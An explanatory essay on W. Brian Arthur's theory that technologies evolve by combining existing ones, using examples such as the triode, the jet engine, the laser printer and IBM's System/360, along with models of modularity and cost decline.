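# Combinatorial Evolution of Technology: How New Technologies Arise from Existing Ones

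## What does it mean to say that technology evolves by combination?

The combinatorial evolution of technology is the theory that new technologies arise mainly when people combine existing ones, and that each new technology can then become a part of later ones. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, stated the theory most fully in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, but versions of the idea go back to the late nineteenth century. Its main rival is the Darwinian theory that technologies change by small variations and the better variants survive. If Arthur is right, what a society can invent depends heavily on what it has already invented, which raises the question of whether invention speeds up as the stock of technology grows.

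Early radio shows the process on a small scale. In the early 1900s radio signals were feeble, and the American inventor Lee de Forest was looking for a better way to detect them. He made the triode by adding a third electrode to a two-electrode vacuum tube. According to Arthur's *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his 2009 book, de Forest hoped that the triode would amplify the signal, but it did not. Then in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with other circuit parts to make a working amplifier. Slightly rearranging the amplifier's coils, capacitors and resistors gave them an oscillator, a circuit that generates a radio wave of a single frequency.

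*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) includes a further step, the heterodyne mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. Combining two waves of different frequencies produces new frequencies at their sum and their difference. A receiver that mixes an incoming signal at 1,000 kilohertz with its own wave at 900 kilohertz therefore gets a version of the signal at 100 kilohertz. Engineers needed the amplifier and the oscillator before they could build the mixer. They used these circuits and some other standard parts to build continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, which made broadcasting possible.

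In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) defines technology broadly, as a means to fulfil a human purpose. This includes methods and processes as well as devices, so the Haber process for making ammonia and a speech-recognition algorithm are both technologies. A component is a technology, whether a device, method or module, that people can build into another technology. A phenomenon is a natural effect that a technology uses, such as the reflection of radio waves from metal, on which radar depends. Recombination means putting existing components together in a new way.

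Software fits the definition as well as hardware does. Much current speech recognition, for example, runs on neural networks. A neural network is a program that computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training automatically adjusts those weights, over many examples, until the program does better at a chosen task. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run such a program and, more loosely, the hardware that supplies it.

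### Four claims that can come apart

Arthur tends to present the theory as one connected story. It contains at least four claims, though, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The composition claim is that every technology consists of components that are themselves technologies. A broadcasting station contains a transmitter, the transmitter contains an oscillator, the oscillator contains an amplifier, and the amplifier contains a triode. Arthur counts each of these as a technology because each has its own function. Taken literally, the claim has exceptions, because dividing a technology into parts has to stop somewhere. Arthur himself gives the example of a rivet, which may have only one part.

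The origin claim is that new technologies come into being by combining existing ones, not by small changes to a single ancestor. This is a claim about history, and it could be false even if the composition claim is true, because nobody can establish how a machine arose by looking inside the finished product. A bird consists of organs that each do a job, but birds did not arise by combining a ready-made heart with ready-made wings. Arthur (2009) points out in *Does Technology Evolve?* that the original jet engine was quite simple, while present ones have tens of thousands of parts, so most of what a mechanic finds in a modern engine was added during later development. The mechanic could find technologies at every level of the engine and still not know whether the first jet engine was a new combination or the last in a long series of modified older engines.

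The accumulation claim is that each new technology becomes a possible component of later ones, so growth in the stock of technologies makes further growth possible. For example, De Forest wanted a better detector when he developed the triode, but in a somewhat different circuit it also worked as a relay, a switch that a small voltage opens or closes. Engineers wired relays together into logic circuits, and logic circuits into early computers. By Arthur's count, the triode took about four decades to become a key part of both radio and computing.

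But the origin claim could hold even if new technologies never became components of later ones. A cook can invent dishes from the same larder for years, but if no dish becomes an ingredient of another, the larder is no fuller than before. Actual technology seems to lie somewhere between the cook's dishes and the triode. Arthur says in his 2009 talk that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose and that just a few become building blocks. He and Polak found the same pattern in a simulation that wired logic circuits together at random. Accumulation therefore depends on a minority of inventions, so a raw count of inventions is a poor guide to how fast the stock of useful building blocks is growing.

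The acceleration claim adds that technological growth tends to speed up because possible combinations multiply faster than components. Ten components make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the pairs, and combinations of three or more parts multiply faster still. But the prediction also requires that people can search the larger space. Suppose engineers have time to test ten pairs a year and one pair in ten works. The stock then grows by one component a year, however many pairs remain untried. The accumulation claim still holds, because every new component is available for later use, but growth never speeds up.

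A growing population with more engineers would produce more inventions each year even if the number of possible combinations had no effect, so a historical record of accelerating invention would not be enough to show that technology evolves by combination.

### Where Arthur parts from Darwin

Writers have been trying to apply Darwin's mechanism to technology since the 1860s. Arthur reconstructs their reasoning in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*. A technology has many designers, and their different ideas produce variation. Later designers copy the variants that perform better and carry their small differences forward. Over time these differences add up to something new.

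Arthur accepts that existing technologies, such as the helicopter and the mobile phone, progress by variation and selection, but he objects to using this account to explain how technologies first appear. The jet engine did not come from a steady accumulation of changes to the piston engine, nor did the computer come from accumulated changes to electromechanical calculators. A piston engine pulls an aircraft by turning a propeller, whereas a turbojet drives a stream of gas backward and takes its thrust from the reaction. Adjusting pistons does not lead to that other principle, so somebody has to think of using it. His 2007 paper makes the same point about radar, which did not emerge from random variation of 1930s radio circuits. The paper does allow for technologies without a deliberate originator, such as trading contracts and social institutions. In these cases, one of several practices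 gains followers, partly by chance, and other people then find it worthwhile to conform.

Arthur (2019) keeps Darwin's idea of common descent, saying in *Combinatorial evolution* that all technologies, like all species, can trace their ancestry back to earlier ones. A new species of finch branches off from one older species, but a new technology can have several parents. The laser printer, which Gary Starkweather got working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the early 1970s, combined at least three existing technologies: the computer, the laser and the copier. Computer printers of the time worked like typewriters and could not print images. Starkweather had a computer steer a laser beam so that it drew the page on the drum of a Xerox copier, where electric charge makes the toner stick.

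The disagreement is less deep than some of Arthur's phrasing suggests. In the slides for his lecture *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*, Arthur (2016) concedes that combination occurs in biology too, and that a good deal of Darwinian evolution follows once a technology exists. He has mentioned bacteria that share genes, and the complex cells of plants and animals, which he regards as combinations of simpler structures. He argues only that combination is rare in biology and dominant in technology, at least where new kinds of thing are concerned.

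The verdict depends on what counts as a new kind of technology. For Arthur, a technology is new if it achieves its purpose by a new principle. He therefore classes James Watt's steam engine, which added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine, as an improvement, though he notes that improvements can matter more economically than inventions. A Darwinian could fairly complain that this definition excludes many of the gradual cases from the start, and Arthur admits that the boundary has grey areas. But the complaint does not apply to the laser printer. However it is classified, it combined three lines of technology, and an account of small changes to a single ancestor leaves out two of them.

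### "Creates itself from itself"

Arthur describes technology as creating itself from itself, or as "autopoietic", a word that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined from the Greek for systems that produce themselves. People still do the inventing, he says, and technology has no consciousness or purposes. He compares it to a coral reef, which builds itself from itself through the activities of small organisms. The description holds, he writes, "providing we bracket human activity and take it as given".

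With that proviso, the claim is that an inventor can only make a new device with methods and parts that exist or that someone can construct from existing ones, so the present stock limits what can come next. If technologies had appeared in a different order, people would have built different things from them. According to Arthur, two other inputs keep the process going: human needs, including those that technologies create, and the capture of natural phenomena that nobody had used before.

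The proviso leaves open the large question of what sets the speed of technology's growth. A reef grows only as fast as its organisms work. If it takes ever more inventors to keep the stock of technology growing at the same pace, then "self-creating" describes only where the parts come from.

Penicillin is a technology because it is a means of curing infections, but it does not look like a combination of earlier technologies, since a mould makes it. Arthur raises this example himself. He answers that turning Alexander Fleming's discovery into a working therapy took different existing biochemical processes to isolate the active substance, purify it, and produce and deliver it. He grants that deciding which of these processes count as parents is partly a matter of taste. Strictly speaking, he says, existing technologies make new ones possible, and it is looser to say that new ones arise from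 a combination of them.

This concession matters because almost anything people make has parents if the tools used to manufacture it count. Unlike a laser printer, which contains a laser, a dose of penicillin does not contain the process used to purify it. The origin claim is more informative, and more likely to be wrong, when "combination" refers only to parts that end up in the product.

### Earlier versions of the idea

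In his 2007 paper, Arthur credits the combinatorial view to earlier writers. The engineer Robert Thurston had made the point in 1889 and the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1911, though in Arthur's judgement neither developed it into a theory of invention. Schumpeter argued in his *Theory of Economic Development* (published in 1911 but dated 1912; Kurz 2012, *Schumpeter's New Combinations*) that economic development results from "new combinations" of materials and forces in production. Entrepreneurs carry these out, usually in new firms. He remarked that the owners of stagecoaches were not in general the people who built the railways. His claim concerns who changes an economy and how, and doesn't address how a technology such as the locomotive is itself put together.

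In the 1920s and 1930s, a group of American writers reacted against the belief that great inventions come from the genius of great men. They held that invention is a process of combining existing technologies into new ones, a position the science writer Waldemar Kaempffert (1930) shared. The sociologist William Ogburn had gone further in *Social Change* (1922), where he argued that the number of inventions depends on the size of the material culture, his term for the stock of things and techniques a society already has. For example, he argued that people of the last ice age could not have invented the streetcar from what they had. He likened the growth of invention to compound interest, in which interest is added to the principal and earns more interest.

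Here Ogburn already makes both the accumulation and acceleration claims, nearly ninety years before Arthur's book. He also saw some of their limits. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a study of Ogburn's work, quotes him complaining that people overrate how cumulative invention is and forget how much gets lost. Later scholars, including the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin and the economist Jacob Schmookler, criticised his exponential curve.

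Ogburn's best-known evidence was a list, compiled with Dorothy Thomas, of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed. Such coincidences would be expected if an invention becomes possible once its ingredients exist, but also if many people felt the same need at the same time. Ogburn attributed them to both causes, so the list supports the importance of the surrounding culture more than it supports combination in particular.

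Like Arthur, Ogburn's colleague S. Colum Gilfillan saw invention as combination, but he thought it worked by accumulating minor details and small improvements, in some cases over centuries. Ogburn agreed that most inventions are slight improvements on an existing device. Both men therefore accepted combination and gradual change together, whereas Arthur's claim about how technologies originate opposes the two. Arthur's account fits the jet engine, but Gilfillan's may well be the better description of the many minor inventions. Arthur would have little reason to dispute this, since he explains improvement by Darwin's mechanism.

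The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher came closest to Arthur's distinction. His *Technical Change and Capital Formation* distinguishes novelty that comes from engineers' skilled everyday work from novelty that comes from acts of insight. His 1929 theory drew on gestalt psychology, the study of how minds perceive whole patterns, and especially on Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with chimpanzees. Köhler put fruit out of their reach, and under the right conditions a chimpanzee would suddenly pick up a nearby stick and use it to reach the fruit. Usher divided human invention into four steps. First, someone perceives a problem as an incomplete pattern. Second, events or thought happen to bring together everything a solution needs. Third, the act of insight occurs. Fourth, the inventor studies the solution critically and works it into its full context.

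Arthur calls this the most interesting of the early theories and "not entirely wrong", but he objects to the second step, where the crucial arrangement of elements is found by luck or by trial and error. He argues that relying on chance at that point gives historians very little help in comparing the inventions of radar and the turbojet, or in understanding either one better.

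## What is a technology made of, and where do wholly new components come from?

Usher left the decisive step of invention to luck or trial and error. Arthur wanted a better explanation, and he starts with what a technology consists of. His book rests on three principles: a technology is a combination of components, each component is itself a technology, and every technology harnesses some phenomenon, usually several. The first two principles cover only the components, but the phenomena matter a good deal for whether technology can drive its own growth.

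Arthur separates a phenomenon from the principle that puts it to use. Air pressure falls with altitude whether or not anyone uses this fact, so it is a phenomenon, while the idea of measuring altitude by measuring air pressure is a principle. The Santa Fe Institute's page summarising *The Nature of Technology* gives oil refining as an example. The components of vaporised crude oil condense at different temperatures, and a refinery uses this to separate them.

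Arthur says every technology must exploit some effect, because one that exploited nothing could achieve nothing. He also counts effects from logic, behaviour and organisation. The heterodyne mixer, for instance, relies on a mathematical fact about adding waves. Because he defines effects so broadly, the principle is almost true by definition. It becomes informative when one asks which effects people have captured and how.

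### Taking a jet engine apart

A jet engine takes in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and throws the hot gas out of the back. The engine as a whole exploits one phenomenon, the reaction to that stream of gas (Newton's third law). A rocket uses the same effect but has to carry its own oxidiser, according to a handbook from the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

A jet engine is made of an air intake, compressor, combustor, turbine and exhaust nozzle. According to NASA's beginner's guide to propulsion, a shaft joins the turbine to the compressor, and the combustor sits between them. The hot gas spins the turbine, which drives the compressor, and the nozzle speeds up the gas on its way out. These components also rely on physical effects. Fuel releases heat when it burns, and hot gas expands. The shape of a passage changes the speed and pressure of the air inside it. The Naval Aviation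 Schools Command distinguishes a diffuser, which slows the air and raises its pressure, from a nozzle, which speeds the air up and lowers its pressure.

Each component then needs others to keep it working. Compressed air tends to blow backward, so the compressor has a bleed system to control these surges and another system that adjusts the angle of its vanes to the speed of the air. In the combustor, the gas reaches about 1,800 to 2,000 °C after combustion, according to Pilotfriend's *the jet engine components*, a guide on an aviation website. That is far too hot for the turbine, so about 60 per cent of the air enters the combustor gradually to cool the gas instead of taking part in the burning.

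Gas enters the first row of the turbine at around 1,400 °C, according to the University of Cambridge's *Coatings for turbine blades*. Foundry Management & Technology's *Appreciate the Significance of Single-Crystal Turbine Blades* reports that the nickel alloys in the blades, if cast in the ordinary way, soften and melt between about 1,240 and 1,371 °C. The blades therefore work in gas hot enough to melt them.

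A turbine blade is therefore itself a small technology. *Thermal Mechanical Fatigue Crack Growth Testing*, a paper on materials for these engines, lists three features that help the blade withstand heat: an alloy cast as a single crystal, a ceramic coating, and channels and holes for cooling air. Ordinary metal consists of many small grains and slowly deforms along the boundaries between them at high temperatures, but a single crystal has no such boundaries. The coating conducts heat poorly and the air carries heat away, which together bring the metal down to about 930 °C.

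The division into parts stops at the cooling hole. The hole's purpose is to let cool air out over the surface of the blade, but it has no components, so only the phenomenon it uses is left. Phenomena also appear at higher levels. The reaction that pushes the aircraft forward, for example, belongs to the engine as a whole.

Arthur says that such hierarchies can run five or six layers deep and that they are not perfect trees, since subsystems can interact across levels. For example, the air that cools the turbine blades comes from the compressor, so an engineer who changes the compressor may have to reconsider the blades.

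Arthur holds that the components of a technology are themselves technologies. Dan Gordon, who reviewed Arthur's book in *An -ology of technology* (Issues in Science and Technology), thinks this principle "adds little to the argument". That seems fair if the principle is only a description of finished machines, but Arthur also needs it to explain invention. If a component is a technology, then an inventor who lacks one can invent it in the same way as the whole device.

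### From a need to a working engine

In *The structure of invention*, Arthur describes invention as linking a need to an effect that can satisfy it. An inventor may start with the need and look for a principle, or start with a newly discovered effect and look for a use. At first the principle is only an idea. Making it work raises problems that each need their own principle and parts, and these may raise further problems. The process ends when people can solve every remaining problem with parts that already exist or that they know how to make.

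The turbojet started from a need. In the 1920s aircraft designers realised that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. But piston engines had trouble drawing in enough oxygen there, and propellers had less air to push against. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each turned these limitations into a technical problem. Whittle wanted a light, efficient power unit that could compensate for the thin air and, if possible, do without a propeller. Von Ohain wanted air to flow steadily through the engine and slow down before reaching any component sensitive to speeds near that of sound.

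In 1929 Whittle was considering several principles, all borrowed from other uses, including a rocket, a rotating nozzle, a propeller driven by a turbine, and a jet of air produced by a fan that a piston engine would drive. Then, he recalled, "it suddenly occurred to me to substitute a turbine for the piston engine". The new design kept the jet from the piston-and-fan scheme and, like the propeller scheme, used a turbine. This solved the main problem but created another in one of the components, because the compressor had to reach a much higher pressure ratio than he had planned.

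The Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa reports a later talk in which Arthur said that Whittle used compressors, turbines and combustors, which were all known technologies. These kinds of component did exist, but Whittle could not simply order the ones he needed. In his early tests the combustion chambers overheated and distorted, soot clogged the tubes that vaporised the fuel, and the gas came out unevenly heated. He also needed compression ratios beyond the standards of the time.

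These details come from Arthur's own 2007 paper, where he says Whittle handled the problems by stretching standard engineering. But stretching an existing combustor until it survives inside a jet engine looks a lot like the gradual modification that Arthur says takes over once a technology exists. His claim about origins fits the turbojet as a whole better than each of its parts.

Inventors in Britain and Germany created and began developing the jet engine at almost the same time, according to the Foundation for Economic Education. This makes it less plausible that the engine came from a purely lucky arrangement of ideas. Either a common stock of parts or a common need could explain the timing, as with the coincidences on Ogburn's list.

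Gary Starkweather's laser printer shows more clearly how one problem leads to another. He wanted a laser beam to scan lines across a copier drum, but the laser unit was too heavy to move back and forth thousands of times a second, so he kept it still and swept the beam with a rotating mirror that had many flat faces. Neighbouring faces had to line up to within 6 arc-seconds (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree) to avoid distorting the image, but machining a mirror that precisely cost too much. Starkweather, whose main expertise was optics, arrived at a design he could build by adding a cylindrical lens that kept the lines close together even if the faces were slightly misaligned.

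Sometimes the idea for a technology is decades old, and the real invention is a missing component. In 1904, the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used radio waves to prevent collisions at sea. Arthur considers the most important British contribution to radar to be the cavity magnetron, which produces powerful microwaves. John Randall and Harry Boot arrived at it by combining the high power of the magnetron with the resonant cavities of the klystron, both existing tubes. This is good evidence for the accumulation claim, since better radar had to wait for a component that drew on earlier ones.

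Arthur adds that inventors tend to think less about parts than about "functionalities", general-purpose actions that they know how to carry out. Ernest Lawrence, for example, arrived at the cyclotron by thinking about what electric and magnetic fields do to particles. He wanted to accelerate charged particles without the extremely high voltages that other proposals required. He came across Rolf Wideröe's suggestion to send the particles through a row of tubes, with a fairly low alternating voltage accelerating them at each gap, but calculated that the row would be impracticably long for the energies he wanted. He knew that a magnetic field makes charged particles travel in circles, so he could replace the row with two half-circular containers, and the particles would gain speed each time they crossed between them. The finished machine combines a magnet, an oscillating electric field and the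 two containers.

### Capturing new phenomena

Lawrence could use these effects because physicists had already discovered them. In his 2009 talk, Arthur says he came to see that a theory based on combination alone could not explain how people got from the earliest technologies, made of materials such as flint and obsidian, to magnetic resonance imaging. He argues that every so often people use existing technologies to capture a phenomenon that nobody had used before, which gives them a new kind of building block.

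Magnetic resonance shows how existing components can turn a natural effect into a new component. Hydrogen nuclei behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, they absorb radio waves of a particular frequency and then emit a faint radio signal. To detect it, physicists needed magnets, radio transmitters and sensitive receivers, all of which they already had. Once they could produce the signal reliably, the apparatus could serve as a component. The signal's frequency depends on the strength of the field, so if engineers vary the field slightly across a patient's body, they can use the frequency to work out where a signal came from. An MRI scanner combines the resonance apparatus with extra coils that vary the field and a computer that turns the signals into an image.

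The first phenomena that people used needed no instruments. Arthur's book gives the examples of flint, which flakes into a blade when chipped, and bent wood, which stores energy and so can serve as a bow. With fire, people then discovered that certain ores yield metal when heated. Much later, scientists captured finer effects with instruments such as the thermometer and the torsion balance, which measures very small forces by the twist of a fibre. Such instruments help to produce a technology by revealing the effect it depends on, but they do not become part of it, just as the processes that purify penicillin do not become part of the drug.

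The time it takes to turn a phenomenon into a technology varies a lot. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895, and their medical use was obvious. Within two months he was circulating an article with pictures of the bones in his wife's hand. Penicillin took much longer. John Tyndall had noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1876, and André Gratia noticed it in the 1920s, but Alexander Fleming was the one who clearly stated a use for it and experimented towards a treatment. He lacked the expertise to turn the active substance into a drug, so a team of biochemists under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford did this work. Usable penicillin came 13 years after Fleming's first observation.

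### Does technology still create itself?

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur argues that combination also accounts for how technologies use phenomena. Radar depends on metal reflecting radio waves, and engineers harnessed that reflection with existing transmitters, circuits and receivers, so he concludes that "we are back at the same mechanism". He is right that capturing a phenomenon takes existing technology, but the reflection was not one of the components. If metal did not reflect radio waves, the same transmitters and receivers would have detected no aircraft, and nobody could have learned whether it did from a list of the available components. Arthur himself accepts that in a universe with different phenomena we would have had different technologies.

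In a note to their 2004 paper, Arthur and Polak say that the idea of technology creating itself "requires a qualification", because all technologies ultimately come from harnessed phenomena. Besides the proviso about human activity, they add the condition that one must regard existing technologies as the means by which people harness phenomena.

These conditions considerably weaken the accumulation claim. The stock of components may still contribute to its own growth, but that growth also depends on human work and discoveries about nature, neither of which has to increase in step with the number of components.

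Arthur says that phenomena come in clusters. Between 1800 and 1875, scientists came to understand capacitance, induction and other electrical effects, and technologies such as the transformer, the telegraph and the telephone followed. Such a cluster can give rise to a domain, or family of related technologies. If the next cluster comes late, inventors could have more components than ever and still be short of fundamentally new ones. Arthur and Polak's simulation can't test how much this matters, because each run builds everything from a fixed set of primitives, usually a single kind of logic gate, and never adds anything like a new phenomenon.

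Arthur argues that producing radically new technologies takes craft knowledge as well as building blocks, investment in laboratories and knowledge of scientific phenomena. This craft knowledge includes how to handle newly discovered effects, what is likely to fail and whom to ask. Researchers at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge had it in atomic physics during the first three decades of the twentieth century. It takes decades to build up in one place, and it spreads when methods reach the textbooks and researchers move elsewhere. Two countries with access to the same components could therefore invent at very different rates.

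## Why are some components easier to recombine than others?

Even when engineers have the right craft knowledge, some components are much easier to build into new designs than others, mainly because they depend less on what surrounds them. A standard electric motor will drive a pump or a fan with hardly any change, whereas a cooled turbine blade works only in an engine that supplies it with air at the right pressure.

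### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon used a parable to explain why stable sub-assemblies matter. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the sub-assembly he is working on.

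If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes a whole watch on about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora finishes a ten-part assembly on nine attempts out of ten. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed that this answer was too high by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996) gives the correct method in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT course.

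If p is the chance of an interruption, adding one part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have assembled all the earlier parts. Adding up the steps for an assembly of k parts gives:

S(k) = [1/(1 − p)^k − 1] / p

For Tempus, with k = 1,000 and p = 0.01, this comes to 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten. He has 111 assemblies to make (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps in total, which makes him nearly 2,000 times faster than Tempus.

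The size of this advantage depends heavily on the interruption rate. At 0.1 per cent, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. With no interruptions, Tempus would be faster, taking 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110, because Hora has extra assemblies to join. Stable sub-assemblies matter most when failure is common, as it is in invention. Simon didn't take his figure literally. He concluded that the time a complex system needs to evolve depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms are available.

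In technology, a stable intermediate form is a component that already works. Engineers who failed to build a radio transmitter did not have to reinvent the amplifier before trying again. They could also treat the amplifier as a single part and ignore its internal workings. This is called encapsulation, and Arthur and Polak built it into their circuit simulation.

Simon thought most complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly across subsystems. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, found this a little optimistic. He argued that the links between subsystems are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in general. The jet engine gives both views some support, because engineers can mostly think about the compressor and the turbine separately, but cooling air links the two.

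### Design rules and the IBM System/360

A stable component is easier to reuse if engineers also know how to connect it to other things. An interface is the set of conditions at the boundary between two parts, such as the shape of a plug and the voltage it carries. In a modular design, parts interact only through fixed interfaces, so engineers can change each part separately. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School call the shared constraints "design rules". Baldwin defined them on the podcast The Innovation Show as explicit constraints that let people who had no part in the original design build things compatible with it.

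Baldwin and Clark's main case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. Until then, engineers had to design each new computer system from scratch, and only new systems could use new technologies, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000). A customer who wanted a faster machine might have to pay to rewrite its programs.

In January 1962 an IBM task force recommended a single family of compatible computers, with a "standard interface" for all peripheral equipment, such as printers and tape drives. The task force estimated that programming would cost $125 million, at a time when IBM was spending $10 million a year on it, according to History of Computer Communications. The full project eventually cost more than $5 billion, according to the Computer History Museum. IBM also stopped developing its six existing product lines.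 O'Reilly's *Case Study*, a chapter on the machine's architecture, calls this the boldest decision because it left IBM's customers open to rivals selling computers compatible with the old lines.

The design rules let engineers replace one part of a computer and keep the rest, so a company could use a successful redesign of one part even if the redesign of another failed. Suppose engineers redesign both the processor and the disk drive, and each redesign is equally likely to add 10 units of value or to take 10 away. If the company must adopt both or neither, it gains 20 when both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise does no better than keeping the old machine, so its expected gain is 5. If it can accept or reject each part separately, it expects to gain 5 from each, so modularity doubles the expected value of the same engineering work.

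The company can also try several versions of one module and keep the best. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) expresses the value of this as the expected maximum of k designs run in parallel. If the quality of designs follows a bell curve, the best of two is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. Each extra trial helps less than the one before, so running many makes sense only where results vary widely and trials are cheap. A third consideration, in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), is how visible a module is to the rest of the system. Changing a visible module forces changes elsewhere, which makes every experiment on it more expensive.

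Other firms took up the options IBM had created by attaching their own devices at the connection points IBM had designed for its own equipment. These interfaces were too simple for IBM to patent. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the computer industry, and 80 per cent of them made modules instead of whole systems. Baldwin (2023) gives these figures in *Design rules*, a retrospective on the research, but admits that the causal argument rested on one case and on the order of events. She and Clark had shown in a thought experiment that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable integrated one. Their formula requires an estimate of how widely the results of untried designs will vary, and Baldwin now thinks nobody can reliably make this estimate for many technologies. The general result still holds, because a set of separate choices is worth at least as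 much as one all-or-nothing choice, whatever the odds.

### Does interdependence slow invention and improvement?

In *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for the effect in patents. The US patent office files each patent under one or more narrow subclasses, which Fleming and Sorenson treated as the patent's components. They scored each subclass by dividing the number of other subclasses it had appeared with by the number of patents it had appeared in. A subclass that had appeared with 80 others in 100 earlier patents scores 0.8, while one that had appeared with only five others in 100 patents scores 0.05. They took a low score as a sign that the component depends heavily on particular partners, and combined the scores into a measure of interdependence for each patent.

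They applied this to about 17,000 patents from May and June 1990 and counted how often later patents cited each one. Citations were highest at intermediate interdependence and fell on either side. A plausible reason is that parts that barely interact produce little beyond what each does alone, while strong interactions make it hard to find an arrangement that works. Both measures are indirect. A subclass may have few partners because nobody had a reason to combine it with others, and citations record later use by inventors, not economic value.

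In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) studied the problem with a mathematical model of falling costs. A technology in the model has n components, and changing one also changes the costs of d − 1 others. At each step, the model picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and those d − 1 others, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

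Take a single component first, with a cost of c between 0 and 1 and new costs spread evenly over that range. A new draw beats the current cost with probability c, and a successful draw cuts the cost by half on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c²/2, so progress slows as the component gets cheaper, and in the long run cost declines in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. When d components change together, their new costs have to come out low at the same time, which is much less likely. McNerney and colleagues show that cost then falls in proportion to:

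t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve an individual component. If γ is 1 and components are independent, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each change instead affects three components, doubling the attempts only reduces the cost to about 80 per cent of its earlier level, a typical result in industry when cumulative production doubles. Halving the cost would take eight times as many attempts with three linked components and about a thousand times as many with ten.

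The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate, so a large technology can improve as fast as a small one if each part affects few others. When the number of links varies between components, the component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the cost and limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is one such bottleneck, the cost falls in occasional jumps. If there are several comparable ones, it falls more steadily.

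McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the model by comparing the design complexity of real technologies with their cost histories, but did not do so in the paper. The test would be difficult because γ is hard to measure separately and compiling the list of dependencies takes a lot of work. Baldwin notes that often only the people doing the work know which tasks depend on which, and they may not realise that they know. The model also assumes a fixed design and blind trial and error, whereas engineers learn from earlier attempts and can redesign the dependencies. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that this and related models leave out the exchange between science and technology, which seems necessary to explain much of the history of radio or the jet engine.

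In the model, fewer links between components always mean faster improvement in the long run, but the patents Fleming and Sorenson studied were less useful when their components were too independent. The two results may be compatible, because the model is about making an existing design cheaper and the patent study is about how useful a new combination turns out to be. A design that is easy to improve part by part may not have been a very useful combination to begin with.

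### What modularity costs

Saltzer lists several arguments against building hierarchically that Simon's paper leaves out. A hierarchical design may need more components, may rule out a function that somebody needs, and can be hard to adapt to new circumstances. The right division into parts can also be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones, so a designer who fixes the interfaces too early risks making a poor division permanent.

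Interfaces are hard to change once many people have built on them. Saltzer cites an unconfirmed report that Windows 95 started up through older 16-bit software and an earlier operating system, so computers had to keep some obsolete processor features that Windows used only to start up.

Fixed interfaces can also hide gains that require changing several parts at once. An engineer who can change only the compressor will never discover a better engine that needs a different compressor, combustor and turbine together. Baldwin found that throughout the history of computers, some designers tried to create options through modularity while others wanted to integrate the components for higher performance.

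In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished knowledge of components from knowledge of how components fit together, which they called architectural knowledge. An established firm builds its architectural knowledge into its departments, habits and channels of communication, where it's easy to overlook. When a competitor rearranges familiar components, the firm's engineers may recognise all the parts but miss the importance of the new links between them.

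Their evidence came from the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The industry went through several generations between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s, and a different firm led each one. Kasper Instruments, for example, had succeeded with contact aligners, in which the patterned mask touches the wafer. Its next machine separated the two by a small gap, which prevented damage but made accuracy depend on how the gap-setting mechanism interacted with the rest of the machine. When Canon brought out a better version, Kasper's engineers examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. This is one industry, and its firms may have failed for other reasons too, but the case shows that owning all the components does not guarantee that a firm can recombine them.

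### Standard parts in AI

AI developers work with an unusually large stock of reusable parts. Frameworks such as PyTorch supply the layers of a neural network as modules that take in and output arrays of numbers. They also calculate how each weight should change during training, so a researcher can insert a new kind of layer without rederiving the mathematics for the whole network.

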